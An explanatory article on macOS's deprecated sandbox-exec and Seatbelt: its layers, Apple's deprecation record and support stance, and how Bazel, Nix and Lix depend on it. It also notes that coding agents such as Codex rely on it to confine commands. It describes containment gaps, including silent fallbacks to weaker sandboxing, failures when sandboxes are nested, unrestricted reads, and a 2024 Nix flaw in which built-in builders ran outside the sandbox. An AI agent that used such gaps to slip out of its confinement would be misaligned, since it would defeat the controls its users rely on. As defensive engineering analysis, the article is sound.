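# How durable is macOS sandbox-exec? Evidence from Bazel, Nix, Swift Package Manager and Chromium

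## What sandbox-exec is and which parts of it are deprecated

sandbox-exec is a command-line program that comes with macOS, Apple's operating system for the Mac. It starts another program and restricts what that program can do, for example which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the restrictions, so the program under them cannot lift them. For about ten years Apple has marked the command as deprecated, which means that Apple advises against using it and may withdraw it. The command is still there, and a good deal of software now depends on it or on the system library beneath it.

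Build tools use sandboxing because they run many compilers and scripts, each of which should touch only certain files. Bazel, Google's build tool, runs every compiler invocation in a sandbox (jmmv.dev, 2019). Coding agents, in which a language model writes commands and runs them on the user's machine, use sandboxing because often nobody has read the commands before they run. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that OpenAI's agent Codex uses the macOS sandbox to keep writes inside folders the user has approved and to block outgoing network traffic by default.

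### A short profile, and what happens when a program breaks it

The restrictions come from a profile, a text that lists what the program may and may not do. This one permits everything except network access and writing outside a single folder:

```
(version 1)
(allow default)
(deny network*)
(deny file-write*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/project"))
```

Each asterisk covers a whole family of operations, so the third line blocks all network use and the fourth blocks all writes. The last line makes an exception for one folder and everything below it. If these lines are saved in a file named build.sb, the command `sandbox-exec -f build.sb make` runs the build program make under them. Apple's manual page, *SANDBOX-EXEC(1)* (2017), also describes options for giving the profile as text on the command line (-p) and for choosing a ready-made profile by name (-n). A third option (-D) sets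 variables, so that a tool can reuse one profile for many folders.

Bazel's profile, which jmmv.dev printed in full, has the same structure but more exceptions. It allows network connections within the machine, and writes to the /dev directory and to several temporary, cache and log folders. Ordinary programs need these exceptions. Under the five lines above, for example, a script could not discard its output by sending it to /dev/null.

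Both are allow-default profiles. A deny-default profile starts from `(deny default)` and lists everything the program may do. Igor's Techno Club's tutorial *sandbox-exec* recommends deny-default profiles for untrusted code, though writing one requires careful work to find out what the program needs.

If make, running under the sample profile, starts a script that tries to download a file, the system call that would open the connection fails with EPERM ("Operation not permitted"). The sandbox doesn't kill the script, which may stop with a message, try again, or ignore the failure and carry on, depending on how it was written. *Sandboxing on macOS* (2024), the fullest outside description of the mechanism, explains that returning EPERM is the default, but a profile can choose a different error code or send the program a signal. The kernel part of the sandbox also writes a line to the system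 log, and a helper process called sandboxd may add a report showing which code made the call. Developers use these log entries to find out why a build fails under the sandbox.

Apple's overview page, *SANDBOX(7)*, describes two further properties. New processes inherit the sandbox of the process that started them, so restricting make also restricts the script. The rules generally apply when a program acquires a resource. If the user's shell opens a log file in another folder and passes it to make already open, make can write to it even if the profile forbids writing there.

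### The layers

Developers often call the whole system Seatbelt. Its several parts have different owners and different support commitments, and a tool can depend on one part without depending on the others.

The lowest layer of the sandbox is enforcement in the kernel. According to *Sandboxing on macOS*, the macOS kernel has around 300 hooks, points at which an added component can approve or refuse an operation. Apple's Sandbox kernel extension attaches to many of them. When a program makes a system call that has such a hook, the extension first checks a policy that covers every process on the machine, and then the process's own policy, if it has one. The call goes ahead only if both permit it. A policy at this level is bytecode, a compact list of tests, such as whether the path matches or the file is a symbolic link. Each test leads to another test or to a decision to allow or deny the call.

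The library libsandbox produces that bytecode. Its small interpreter for Scheme, a Lisp dialect, runs the profile once and passes the compiled result to the kernel, which does not receive the profile's text. A profile can therefore fail either when the library compiles the rules or when the kernel applies them.

Profiles use a dialect of Scheme called SBPL, the Sandbox Profile Language. Apple uses it for its own system services and has never documented it for anyone else. In Lovelace's *Crashing in sandbox-exec (FB16964888)* (2025), a bug report on Apple's developer forum, an Apple support engineer replied that, because it is undocumented, SBPL does not count as a programming interface. Outsiders have learned it from the profiles that ship with macOS and from one another. When kerrnel and rsesek redesigned the macOS sandbox for Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is built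 on, they included a short guide to SBPL in their design document because no official one existed.

A program restricts itself by calling C functions that sit above the language. Apple declared one of these, sandbox_init, in a public header file, sandbox.h. In a copy of that header with a 2006–2010 copyright line, Apple documented only one use of the function, choosing one of five named profiles (ready-made sets of rules), and did not document custom rules. One profile blocks internet connections, another blocks all networking through sockets, a third blocks all writes, and a fourth blocks all writes outside temporary folders. The strictest, kSBXProfilePureComputation, blocks every operating system service.

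The function sandbox_init_with_parameters accepts custom rules as SBPL text, along with a list of variables. The same old header declares it in a block reserved for Apple, with a warning that developers should not depend on anything in the block. By 2020, kerrnel and rsesek had to declare the function by hand in their sample code, with a comment that the public header did not contain it. Apple also uses the function in WebKit, Safari's browser engine, which takes the declaration from a private header when Apple's engineers build it with their internal tools.

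The sandbox-exec command is a front end to libsandbox. A macOS process can sandbox itself but not another running process, so the command applies the profile to itself and then executes the program the user named. Lovelace's report includes a crash trace from macOS 15.3.2 in which sandbox-exec calls a compiling function in libsandbox directly rather than through sandbox_init. Apple could therefore delete the command and leave the library working for browsers, or drop sandbox_init from the header and leave the command working for build tools.

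The App Sandbox is the only form of sandboxing that Apple supports for other companies' software. A developer turns it on with an entitlement, a declared permission that becomes part of the program's code signature. Apple's *Enabling App Sandbox* explains that this removes most of the program's capabilities, and that further entitlements restore the ones it needs. Apple's *App Sandbox* makes it a condition for selling through the Mac App Store. The support engineer who answered Lovelace confirmed that the App Sandbox relies on the same underlying implementation. It suits build tools and agents poorly because a developer chooses the entitlements when signing the program, while the folder to protect and the programs to start are known only at run time.

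| Part | Role | Public? | Deprecated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox kernel extension | Enforces the rules | No direct interface for outside developers | No |
| libsandbox | Compiles profiles and passes them to the kernel | Ships with macOS; most of its functions are private | Only its public functions carry the mark |
| SBPL | Language of custom profiles | Undocumented | Never supported, so never formally deprecated |
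| sandbox_init | Lets a program sandbox itself | Yes | Yes, since macOS 10.8 |
| sandbox_init_with_parameters | The same, with a custom profile and variables | Undocumented | No formal mark |
| Named profiles | Five ready-made sets of rules | Yes | Yes, by March 2017; Apple ended them for newly built programs in macOS 27 |
| sandbox-exec | Starts another program under a profile | Yes, with a manual page | Yes, since at least macOS 10.12 |
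| App Sandbox | Restricts a signed program through entitlements | Yes | No |

A function left blank in the last column may lack a deprecation mark only because Apple never offered it for public use, so the blank doesn't mean that tools can safely depend on it. *Sandboxing on macOS* interprets Apple's deprecation as covering all custom sandboxing at this level, with the App Sandbox as the intended replacement.

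### One sandbox per process

A sandboxed process cannot apply a second sandbox. In the old header's comment on sandbox_init, Apple wrote that if a process already has a profile, a new one "is ignored" and the function returns an error. The same applies to inherited sandboxes, so programs launched directly or indirectly by a sandboxed process cannot apply their own.

Problems arise when a tool that uses sandbox-exec runs another tool that also uses it. Homebrew, a package manager for macOS, builds software under sandbox-exec. Some of that software uses Apple's Xcode build tools, which start their own sandbox-exec for Swift packages. *sandbox_apply_container*, a discussion among Homebrew users, describes how the inner command fails with "Operation not permitted" and the installation stops. The outer sandbox is still in force, so nothing has escaped, but the build cannot finish until somebody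 turns off the inner sandbox. A coding agent that runs a developer's ordinary build inside its own sandbox has the same problem.

### When Apple deprecated what

The manual pages show that Apple deprecated sandbox-exec before macOS 10.15, released in 2019, although some secondary accounts date the deprecation to that release. They also show that Apple did not deprecate everything at once.

Apple deprecated the `sandbox_init` function before the five named profiles. Apple's *osx man page for sandbox_init* (2011), dated 15 November, already labels the function DEPRECATED and points developers to the App Sandbox. In *sandbox-darwin.c*, Janiyan (2026) compiled the remote-login software OpenSSH and got a compiler warning, taken from the current header, that the function was "first deprecated in macOS 10.8". Apple released 10.8 in July 2012, eight months after the date on the manual page, so the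 two sources are roughly consistent. The 2011 page does not label the five named profiles as deprecated, but Apple's *sandbox_init(3) [mojave man page]* (2017) labels each of them.

The evidence doesn't show exactly when Apple deprecated the command itself. Apple's *sandbox-exec(1) osx man page* (2008) has no deprecation notice. Apple's *mojave man page for sandbox-exec* (2017), from macOS 10.14, has one, so the deprecation didn't start with 10.15. *Sandbox-exec is deprecated*, a post on the Swift language's forum, places the notice earlier, "at least since macOS 10.12", but its author had no older system to check.

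The notice has been present since at least 10.12, but the record doesn't date it more precisely. The oldest dated page with the notice is from 9 March 2017, when 10.12, released in September 2016, was the current version. The notice may have arrived in an update to 10.12. It may also be older than 10.12, because the page without the notice is almost nine years older than the page with it.

The wording did not change after that. A commenter in Igor_Wiwi's Hacker News thread *macOS's Little-Known Command-Line Sandboxing Tool* found the same notice in macOS 10.13.6 and in macOS 26.3, which was released in early 2026. (Apple's version numbers jumped from 15 to 26 in 2025.) Throughout that time, the notice has not included a date or version for removal.

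### Removal, loud breaks and silent changes

A deprecated interface can become unusable to the tools that depend on it in several ways, and which one occurs matters more for a security boundary than for most software.

Removal means that the command, function or profile is no longer there. This has already happened to `sandbox-simplify`, a minor companion command that tidied up automatically recorded profiles. Apple's *sandbox-simplify(1) osx man page* (2010) describes the command, and the Stack Overflow question *How to sandbox third party applications when `sandbox-exec` is deprecated now?* reports that it has since disappeared from macOS.

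A loud break is a change that makes the tool fail with a visible error. If a new macOS release stopped accepting a word in the sample profile, `sandbox-exec` would print an error and `make` would never start. The user might lose a few hours but would know that something was wrong.

A silent change is one after which the same profile permits or forbids something different, or no longer applies, without a clear error. The Stack Overflow question describes a possible case involving the trace instruction, which recorded the access a program would have needed. The questioner found that macOS still accepted the instruction but no longer produced any output. This is one user's observation, and no restriction became weaker, because tracing is only an aid for writing profiles. It would be far more serious if macOS accepted `(deny network*)` but ignored it, because make would run normally and the build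 would succeed, while the script could send files anywhere.

A tool can detect that sandbox-exec has been removed by looking for the command, and can detect that it has broken if it returns an error. To detect a change that produces no error, somebody has to run a program that should fail under the profile and check that it does.

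## What Apple says about support, and how it retires deprecated features

The deprecation notice in sandbox-exec's manual page gives no reason for the deprecation. It refers developers to Apple's App Sandbox Design Guide, according to a quotation by a user of the Xcode project generator Tuist in *Sandbox manifest builds*. Apple no longer publishes that guide, but newer documentation covers nearly all of it, according to a post on Apple's developer forum. Developers have to look for Apple's reasons in its support engineers' answers to questions.

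### The 2025 reply on custom profiles

*Crashing in sandbox-exec (FB16964888)* gives the most detailed explanation of why a project still uses the deprecated interface. Jade Lovelace wrote the bug report for Lix, a variant of the package manager Nix, after large builds produced profiles that libsandbox could not compile. Lovelace acknowledged the deprecation but described problems with the alternatives. The App Sandbox seemed inapplicable because Lix is not an app. A system extension, a component that adds functions to macOS from outside the kernel, would need notarization, Apple's check on software that developers distribute themselves. That would make it very hard for contributors to develop Lix on their own computers, and the project would have to ship a compiled binary. Running builds in virtual machines looked very hard to implement. Lovelace added that all the browsers use libsandbox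 too.

The engineer who answered signs as Quinn "The Eskimo!" and works in Developer Technical Support, the Apple group that helps outside programmers. Quinn called what Lix was doing unsupported. Quinn wrote that Apple has deprecated everything in the header sandbox.h because SBPL is not a programming interface for outsiders: "Without a supported SBPL, the API is effectively useless."

By Quinn's account, the deprecation is about what Apple will support and isn't necessarily a step towards removal, so Apple could leave the header in place for many more years. But this explanation only partly fits the history. Developers could choose a named profile without writing any SBPL, yet Apple deprecated sandbox_init before it deprecated those profiles. Quinn was also explaining a decision more than thirteen years old, and Apple may have had other reasons for it, such as moving developers to the App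 Sandbox.

Quinn agreed with Lovelace about the browsers and explained the reply's use of "supported". Custom profiles are unsupported in the sense that Developer Technical Support doesn't help with them and Apple considers all of this an implementation detail. Much outside software depends on implementation details, more often by accident than on purpose, so Apple's platform engineers regularly have to choose between improving the implementation and keeping other companies' products working. Quinn's group recommends supported interfaces to avoid making that problem worse.

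So Apple's engineers consider outside products, but sometimes break them anyway. Quinn did not indicate how much weight they give a build tool or a browser in such a decision.

Despite refusing support, Quinn encouraged the bug report because the sandbox team might change the implementation to help. Quinn also disputed that only apps can use the App Sandbox, and suggested that Lix weigh the difficulty of adopting it against the risk of relying on SBPL. Quinn thought a quick prototype would be worth the time, although it might run into the same limits because both kinds of sandbox share an implementation.

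Quinn had given similar answers before. In *sandbox-exec file-write behaves unexpectedly*, a user's rule let one program save files to the desktop but failed for two others, one of them a minimal test program. Quinn said the user could experiment freely but added, "please don't try to ship a product based on it". Quinn did not know why the rule failed, and suggested a virtual machine for running untrusted software. The warning predates a September 2021 comment in the same thread, *Reply to sandbox-exec file-write behaves unexpectedly*.

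The wording is even plainer in *Restricting child process sandbox*, where a developer wanted a sandboxed app to start helper programs under tighter rules than its own. Quinn said this was impossible and added, "We don't support custom sandboxes at all." The supported route is an XPC service, a helper that macOS starts separately and exchanges messages with the app. Quinn noted in passing that the lack of documentation hadn't stopped some people from using custom profiles.

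A coding agent that depends on a custom profile is the kind of product that Quinn advised developers not to ship. Apple has not forbidden such products, and anyone can run the command. But if a rule stops working, an agent's developers can't expect Apple's support staff to tell them why.

### Hyrum's law

Quinn's remark about accidental dependence has a footnote citing Hyrum's law, named after Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer. The law holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the documentation promises. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* illustrates this with hash tables, which store data so that a program can find it quickly. Even if the documentation warns programmers not to rely on the order of a hash table's contents, some will, and their software may fail when a new version of the library changes that order.

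Apple has documented so little about custom profiles that almost everything a build tool relies on is undocumented behaviour, including exactly which operations `file-write*` covers and how many paths a profile can list. Lix's developers discovered the limits on profile size when their profiles exceeded them.

The law gives Apple a reason to be careful, because almost any change will break something for somebody. It also means that Apple's engineers can't know everything that outsiders depend on. The Tuist user who quoted the deprecation notice in *Sandbox manifest builds* thought Apple was quite unlikely to remove sandbox-exec, since Swift Package Manager and probably many other tools need it. That argument is reasonable for removal, which would break all those tools in the same release, but much weaker for a change to what a single rule means. Such a change might affect one tool in one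 configuration, and Apple could make it without learning that anyone had relied on the old meaning.

In 2018, a developer had already asked, in *Sandbox-exec is deprecated*, what would replace sandbox-exec in Swift Package Manager, which builds software written in Apple's programming language Swift. The package manager runs sandbox-exec when it loads a manifest, the file that describes a package. The person who answered knew about the deprecation but had no concrete plan for a replacement. Making sure the deprecation didn't affect users was on the to-do list.

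Although Apple created Swift, this answer doesn't state Apple's position on the sandbox. The answerer wrote as "we" about plans for the package manager and made no claim about what Apple's sandbox team intended. The answer is evidence that in 2018 the package manager's developers were not working to a known removal date. They were still using sandbox-exec years later. In Debian's *Sandbox.swift*, a copy of the source code from Swift 6.0.3, the package manager puts /usr/bin/sandbox-exec in front of the command to be restricted.

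### Questions that documentation would normally answer

In November 2026 two developers asked on Apple's forum for guarantees that a coding agent would also need.

One developer was evaluating an offline command-line tool. A parent process would create a working folder and start the tool through sandbox-exec, and the tool would then create its own output folder there. The proposed profile denied all writes except below the output folder, which would not exist yet when macOS applied the rules. The developer asked whether the exception covered creating the folder itself, whether the tool could get around the rule through symbolic links or other path aliases, and whether denying `process-fork` would stop every way of starting a child process, including the system function `posix_spawn`. The developer also wanted a supported way to check the effective policy for an exact command before running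 it.

The other developer wanted a stricter version of that check, in which an app would start a worker process only after verifying all the file and network restrictions that would apply to it, including inherited ones. If the verification failed or took too long, the app would not start the worker. The developer had read Apple's guidance on the App Sandbox and the documentation for Endpoint Security, an interface that lets security products approve or block program launches. Neither appeared to offer a way to get a process's complete policy before it started.

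Testing can show whether the tool can create the missing folder on one version of macOS. People usually take `subpath` to cover the named folder as well as its contents, which would let the tool create the folder. But Apple has not documented that meaning, so the test would need repeating on the next version.

Checking a policy in advance is harder, because what the worker can do depends on the machine-wide policy and any inherited sandbox as well as the profile. Apple doesn't support custom sandboxes, and Quinn's earlier replies give little reason to expect a supported tool for inspecting them. That leaves developers to try forbidden operations and see whether they are blocked, which checks only the operations they try.

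### How Apple has retired other features

Apple's record with other deprecated features gives a better idea of how it might retire sandbox-exec. Apple has varied widely in how much notice it gives and how it treats existing programs.

Rosetta, which translates programs compiled for Intel processors so they run on Macs with Apple's own chips, had the most orderly schedule. The *macOS Tahoe 26.4 Release Notes* refer to Apple's announcements at its 2025 developer conference and confirm that Rosetta support for apps will end after macOS 27. Version 26.4 also began warning users when they opened an affected app. If Apple keeps to its yearly releases, macOS 28 will arrive more than two years after the conference. Intel programs will continue to run until then, and Apple will keep some support afterwards for older, unmaintained games and for Intel software inside Linux virtual machines.

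Apple also gave developers a way to test for the removal in advance. According to Apple's *macOS Tahoe 26 Release Notes*, a startup setting makes any program that needs Rosetta crash at launch, so a company can see which of the programs it uses still depend on Rosetta. Apple's notice mentions no comparable setting for sandbox-exec, but a toolmaker can approximate one by making its own program behave as if the command were missing.

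Apple retired AGL quite differently. AGL was a library that displayed OpenGL graphics in programs written for Carbon, an old Mac programming interface. Apple removed it from the macOS 26 SDK, the set of headers and libraries that developers use to compile programs for that version. In the release notes, Apple announced the removal as already done and mentioned no transition period. It also wrote that AGL's symbols, the names through which compiled programs find its functions, "now do nothing" on 64-bit systems. An old program can therefore still find and call AGL, but the calls have no effect.

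Retiring a graphics library this way does little harm, because a window might stay blank and the user would notice. Doing the same to a sandbox function could be dangerous. If sandbox_init did nothing but reported success, a program would run unrestricted while its developer believed it was confined. If it did nothing and reported an error, a carefully written program would stop. There is no sign that Apple plans to retire the sandbox functions this way, and its engineers would have an obvious security reason not to. But AGL is a recent case of a function that remained present after it stopped working, and a tool that only checks whether a function exists would not have detected the failure.

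A case closer in age to sandbox-exec comes from Core Data, an Apple framework that programs use to store their data. In macOS 26, Apple ended support for six option keys for an old method of syncing that data through iCloud. It had deprecated the keys more than a decade earlier and had since introduced two replacements. Developers who rebuild an affected program with the new SDK get errors, while programs built with older SDKs log a warning when they open their data. Once a developer removes the keys, the local data remains fully usable but no longer syncs. Apple retired these keys after they had been deprecated for about as long as sandbox-exec has, so ten years of survival is weak evidence that Apple means to keep an interface for good.

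macOS 27 again treats newly built programs differently from existing ones. The Eclectic Light Company's *Deprecations and removals from Golden Gate*, a summary written during the beta period, says that Apple removed the DVDPlayer framework from the SDK but left it in the system until "a future macOS release". Apple likewise ended the named sandbox profiles for newly built programs in macOS 27. A tool that nobody has recompiled may therefore keep working on a new system for some time, and its users may assume that nothing has changed.

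The Eclectic Light Company reports that Apple has repeated its warning that encrypted HFS+, an older disk format, is deprecated and that a future version of macOS will not support it. Existing disks still work in macOS 27. The warning goes further than the long-standing notice on sandbox-exec because it commits Apple to ending support, but Apple has given no date. Apple was vaguer still about AirPort Utility, its program for managing its discontinued Wi-Fi routers. The company stopped including it in clean installations of macOS 27 and declined to guarantee that existing copies would work.

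When Apple changes something for security reasons, it may not exempt existing software. In macOS 26, Apple ended support for several old encryption and key-exchange methods in IKEv2, a protocol for virtual private networks (VPNs). The operating system negotiates these connections, so it can't connect to a VPN that offers only the old methods, regardless of when any software was compiled. The operating system also enforces the sandbox, which is a security mechanism too. If Apple found that a sandbox rule left a vulnerability, it would have good reason to fix it for every program at once.

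### Changes without deprecation

Most of these cases ended with a feature removed or disabled. Apple also changes how features behave while continuing to support them. Since macOS 26, the logging function NSLog has replaced variable text with a "private" placeholder in the system log, a change Apple listed under new features. A program that uses NSLog and searches the log for its own messages would find less than before, even if its code hadn't changed. In macOS 26.4, Apple restricted partial writes to certain file metadata on disks that don't natively support it, and listed that change under resolved issues.

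App Sandbox behavior can also change unexpectedly. One developer reported on Apple's forum that sandboxed apps could no longer open a database's companion files in the second beta of macOS 27.3, although the same documented interface had worked in the first. The developer couldn't tell whether this was a bug or a new rule, but it may well be a bug that Apple will fix before release. Because the interface is documented, the developer could at least file a report showing what it was supposed to do.

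A user of custom profiles has no such document to cite. Apple never promised that a rule would keep its meaning, so it can change the rule without breaking a promise, even if every build that depends on it fails. Quinn's replies make that clear, but they contain no schedule. Apple's other retirements don't supply one either, since Apple gave a date years ahead for some and announced others when the work was already done.

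Beta releases are the earliest warning a toolmaker can get without Apple's cooperation. Apple had issued the second developer beta of macOS 27 by June 2026 and released the final version in September, which left about three months for testing. Smaller updates leave less time, and the 27.3 report shows that a change can first appear in a later beta.

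## How Bazel and Nix use the macOS sandbox

Bazel and Nix run compilers under the macOS sandbox mainly to make builds repeatable. Suppose a program includes a header file, config.h, that its build description doesn't list. The build works on one developer's machine because the compiler happens to find the file there. On a colleague's machine the file is missing or out of date, so the build fails or produces a different program. If a build step can reach only its declared inputs, the first developer discovers the mistake straight away.

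Undeclared inputs cause more trouble when a tool reuses earlier work. According to Bazel's documentation, if an undeclared file changes, Bazel doesn't repeat the step that used it and keeps the old result. Teams often share a cache of finished steps, so one wrong entry affects everyone on the project. A build that works in the sandbox will also probably work when Bazel sends its steps to other machines, which receive only the declared files.

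Nix's developers have the same aim. In *Crashing in sandbox-exec (FB16964888)*, Lovelace wrote that builds should see only the paths they are meant to depend on. Nix applies this to compilers, shells and system libraries as well as source files. Each has its own path under /nix/store, and a package must declare every one it needs.

### One compiler call in Bazel

For a step that compiles main.cc and declares util.h as its only other source file, Bazel creates a new folder of symbolic links, which are entries that point to files stored elsewhere. The folder contains links to main.cc, util.h and any other declared inputs. The compiler runs inside this folder, so if main.cc also includes config.h by a relative path, the compiler can't find it and the build stops. *2.3.2 Sandboxing*, part of a guide to Bazel by the software company VirtusLab, describes this as the first line of defence. This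 method doesn't depend on Apple, since symbolic links work the same way on any Unix-like system.

Next, Bazel generates a profile for the step. VirtusLab's *5.8.3 macOS Sandboxing Challenges*, which follows the source code of Bazel 9.0, describes an allow-default profile with the same structure as the 2019 one. The profile permits writes only in the step's own folder and a few shared ones. Bazel saves the profile to a file and starts the compiler through `/usr/bin/sandbox-exec -f`, along with a small helper program of its own. When the compiler finishes, Bazel moves the declared outputs, such as main.o, to the normal build folder and deletes the temporary one.

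The 2019 profile blocked connections to other machines, but Bazel 9.0 allows them by default. Passing `--nosandbox_default_allow_network` blocks them for every step except those marked as needing the network. Individual steps can also be marked to block them.

The profile has no general rule against reading files. If main.cc includes a header by its absolute path, such as one Homebrew installed, the compiler will usually find it and the undeclared dependency will go unnoticed. Bazel can deny reads of particular paths, but the user has to list them. VirtusLab therefore advises treating a successful sandboxed build as evidence, not proof, that the declarations are complete, and warns against using this sandbox to contain untrusted code.

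Unrestricted reading also makes the folder of links less effective. Some programs follow a link to the original file and then look for other files beside it, where the undeclared ones are. Node.js tools always do this, according to a copy of Bazel issue 29165 on Good First Issue, a site that lists tasks for new contributors. The issue says this is why the new type-checker for the TypeScript language can't run in a Bazel sandbox. It also says that sandboxed steps run much more slowly than unsandboxed ones.

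The request is for a sandbox built on FSKit, a newer Apple interface for adding file systems to macOS. FSKit might let Bazel show the compiler a folder of real files instead of links. Bazel's developers have labelled the request P3, a low priority, and asked for outside help. Even if somebody builds it, Bazel might still need sandbox-exec to block network access and writes elsewhere on the disk.

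### How Bazel falls back

Users normally ask Bazel for the `sandboxed` strategy, which lets Bazel choose the sandboxing method. On a Mac, Bazel prefers `darwin-sandbox`, which uses sandbox-exec. VirtusLab reports that Bazel first checks whether sandbox-exec can run. If it can't, Bazel may switch to `processwrapper-sandbox`, which creates the same folder of links and collects the same outputs but applies no sandbox profile.

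The difference would matter if, for example, a faulty script tried to write to util.h through its link, which would change the original source file. Under darwin-sandbox, the kernel should block the write because the original is outside the permitted folders. Under processwrapper-sandbox, the write would succeed if the user's ordinary file permissions allowed it. Similarly, darwin-sandbox should stop a script from deleting files in the user's home folder, or from connecting to a server when the user has asked Bazel to block the network, but processwrapper-sandbox would not.

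This fallback already happens on machines where sandbox-exec works. macOS sandboxes don't nest, so Bazel uses the weaker method whenever another tool has already sandboxed it. The build then continues, whereas Homebrew's failed. The outer sandbox still applies to every step, but its rules may allow much more than the ones Bazel would have set for each compiler call.

Bazel's documentation calls this a silent fallback and explains how to prevent it. Passing `--spawn_strategy=sandboxed` without listing `local` as an alternative stops Bazel from running steps with no sandboxing at all, but still permits processwrapper-sandbox. To require the macOS mechanism, the user has to name it:

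```
bazel build --spawn_strategy=darwin-sandbox //app:main
```

If darwin-sandbox isn't available, Bazel reports an error at the start of the build. Users can also require it for one kind of step, such as C++ compilation, with `--strategy=CppCompile=darwin-sandbox`. VirtusLab cautions that a strict default doesn't override explicit exceptions, such as steps that a project may already run locally or in a worker (a compiler process that Bazel keeps running between steps). Teams can check which methods Bazel used in the summary it prints after a build.

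Naming the method protects against a missing command but not against a rule that has stopped working. In 2019 Bazel's developers learned from a user that its network blocking no longer worked, so steps could reach the network when the profile was supposed to stop them. According to jmmv.dev, a Bazel engineer's blog, the developers feared Apple had acted on the deprecation in macOS 10.15. They fixed the blocking in Bazel itself on 12 November, with the commit *Fix network sandboxing on macOS* (2019). The commit's short description doesn't explain whether macOS had changed or Bazel had been wrong all along.

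While investigating, the blog's author found a folder of profiles in /usr/share/sandbox that Apple uses to restrict many of its own system services. The author concluded that Apple might remove sandbox-exec but would have to keep the underlying mechanism. Bazel's developers knew the command could disappear and planned to keep watching for changes, but they had limited time and no pressing reason to replace it. The author invited contributors to adapt Bazel to the App Sandbox if that turned out to be the right replacement.

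As of November 2026, Bazel's documentation still lists sandbox-exec as the tool behind darwin-sandbox. Seven years of use show that the command has remained good enough for catching build mistakes. They are weaker evidence about security, because Bazel doesn't restrict file reads and most users accept a silent fallback to running without the sandbox. A build team can tolerate an occasional gap in enforcement that would be serious for someone running hostile code.

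### Nix's profile

Nix takes the opposite approach and starts from a profile that forbids everything. Its code for doing so appears in a patch from March 2024, preserved in Thalheim's *Revert "nix: fix macOS sandbox escape via builtin builders"*. For each build, Nix collects the package's declared dependencies, their own dependencies, and so on down the chain, then writes a rule for every path. A shortened profile for a small package would look roughly like this, with invented names in place of the long codes that Nix puts in real paths:

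```
(version 1)
(deny default)
; ... fixed rules that every build needs ...
(allow file-read* file-write* process-exec
    (subpath "/nix/store/aaa-hello"))
(allow file-read* file-write* process-exec
    (subpath "/nix/store/bbb-bash")
    (subpath "/nix/store/ccc-clang")
    (literal "/nix/store/ddd-builder.sh"))
(allow file-read*
    (literal "/nix")
    (literal "/nix/store"))
```

The first group of permissions covers the folder where the finished package will go. The second covers the dependencies, using `subpath` for folders and `literal` for single files. The last group covers the parent folders, because many programs fail if they can't inspect every folder in a file's path.

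The second group permits writing to the dependencies, which a build should never do. According to a comment in the code, Nix's developers granted this permission because without it the system function `access()`, which programs call to check whether they may use a file, wrongly returned an error. The profile therefore doesn't protect the dependencies from changes, and Nix has to rely on ordinary file permissions, running builds under separate user accounts with few rights.

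The fixed rules reflect what programs turned out to need. Lix's copy lets builds read the macOS version number because some packages look it up. It also lets builds inspect the /dev folder, because otherwise the compiler clang can't write to /dev/null and some configuration tests fail. It allows Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate, only in temporary folders, because a broader rule could in theory let a build escape the sandbox. The developers also added rules for macOS 10.15 and Rosetta 2.

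Nix's profile therefore depends on many more details of macOS than Bazel's does. If Apple moves a file that the shell reads when it starts, Bazel's steps still run because its profile allows reading by default, but Nix's builds visibly fail until somebody adds a rule. This upkeep was still going on in 2025, when Nix's *Release 2.32.0* listed a fix for one configuration of the download library curl, which couldn't look up server names inside the macOS sandbox.

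Most Nix builds get no network access. The exception is fixed-output builds, usually downloads, whose results must match a checksum the package states in advance. Many packages also run tests that connect to a server on the same machine, so Nix has a per-package option to allow local connections. The developer who added it wrote in the commit, now part of the history of Lix, that the option also lets a build look up any internet address by name, because they found no way to permit only lookups of the local machine. SBPL is undocumented, so people outside Apple can't easily tell whether a narrower rule exists.

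### The move to libsandbox

Until 2024, Nix saved its profile to a file and started builders (the programs that carry out builds) through sandbox-exec, much as Bazel does. But a few builders, including one for downloads, are part of Nix itself rather than separate programs. Sandbox-exec couldn't start these, so Nix ran them outside the sandbox.

OSV's *CVE-2024-51481* (2024), the low-severity security advisory published on 31 October 2024, reports that the built-in builders could read files that every user on the machine could read. The package collection nixpkgs carried temporary patches for Nix 2.18 to 2.24 until Emily, a nixpkgs contributor, replaced them with corrected releases such as 2.18.9.

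Nix creates a new process for the build. Since the correction, this process applies the profile to itself by calling sandbox_init_with_parameters before it runs the built-in builder or starts an outside one, which inherits the restrictions. It doesn't use the sandbox-exec command. If the call fails, the process prints "failed to configure sandbox" and exits, so the build doesn't continue unprotected.

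Nix thus replaced a deprecated command that has a manual page with a function that has never had public documentation. Nix's developers had to declare the function by hand, with a comment that all major browsers depend on it. Tosini and Lunaphied made the same change to Lix in *Run all derivation builders inside the sandbox on macOS*. They acknowledged the deprecation but thought the function was unlikely to "materially change without warning" because browsers depend on it.

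Like the Tuist user's argument about removal, this reasoning applies more to the function than to the rules Nix passes to it, because Apple could change a rule that only build tools use without affecting any browser.

Emily was even more confident, calling the deprecated interface extremely unlikely ever to be removed. The remark comes from a change to the nixpkgs version of lowdown, a Markdown converter that sandboxes itself on macOS. The same change shows a drawback of the mechanism. Lowdown's own sandbox calls failed inside Nix builds, presumably because Nix had already applied a sandbox, so nixpkgs needed a second version of lowdown with its sandbox turned off.

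### Why the sandbox is off by default on macOS

Most Mac users of Nix never turn the full sandbox on, which limits this code's effect in practice. According to Nix's manual, the sandbox is on by default on Linux and off on every other system. The developers left it off on macOS when they turned it on for Linux, according to a commit in Lix's *Nix, the purely functional package manager*.

Participants in *(cautiously) enable the sandbox by default on macOS* (jade, 2024) gave several reasons. One quoted a macOS maintainer of nixpkgs who had used a milder form of the sandbox and gave it up because fixing the packages it broke took an enormous amount of time. Another contributor said that on Linux, Nix can give each build its own view of the files, processes and network, while on macOS it can only list what a build may touch, and no single list suits every package. The maintainers of individual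 packages have to adjust the list, and most of them use Linux and don't want to do this work.

Networking is a particular problem because builds on a Mac share one network. If two builds run test servers on port 8080 at the same time, the second server may fail to start. On Linux, both servers can run because each build has a private network. A macOS sandbox profile can permit or forbid local connections, but it can't give each build a separate port 8080. One contributor suggested that Lix could avoid clashes by running such builds one after another.

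Some packages need permissions that the developers are reluctant to give. The database PostgreSQL uses an old form of shared memory that the macOS sandbox blocks. In Lix's *Allow ipc-sysv\* in the Darwin sandbox*, a contributor wanted the sandbox on by default but opposed giving every build unrestricted access to that memory, and wondered whether PostgreSQL could do without it.

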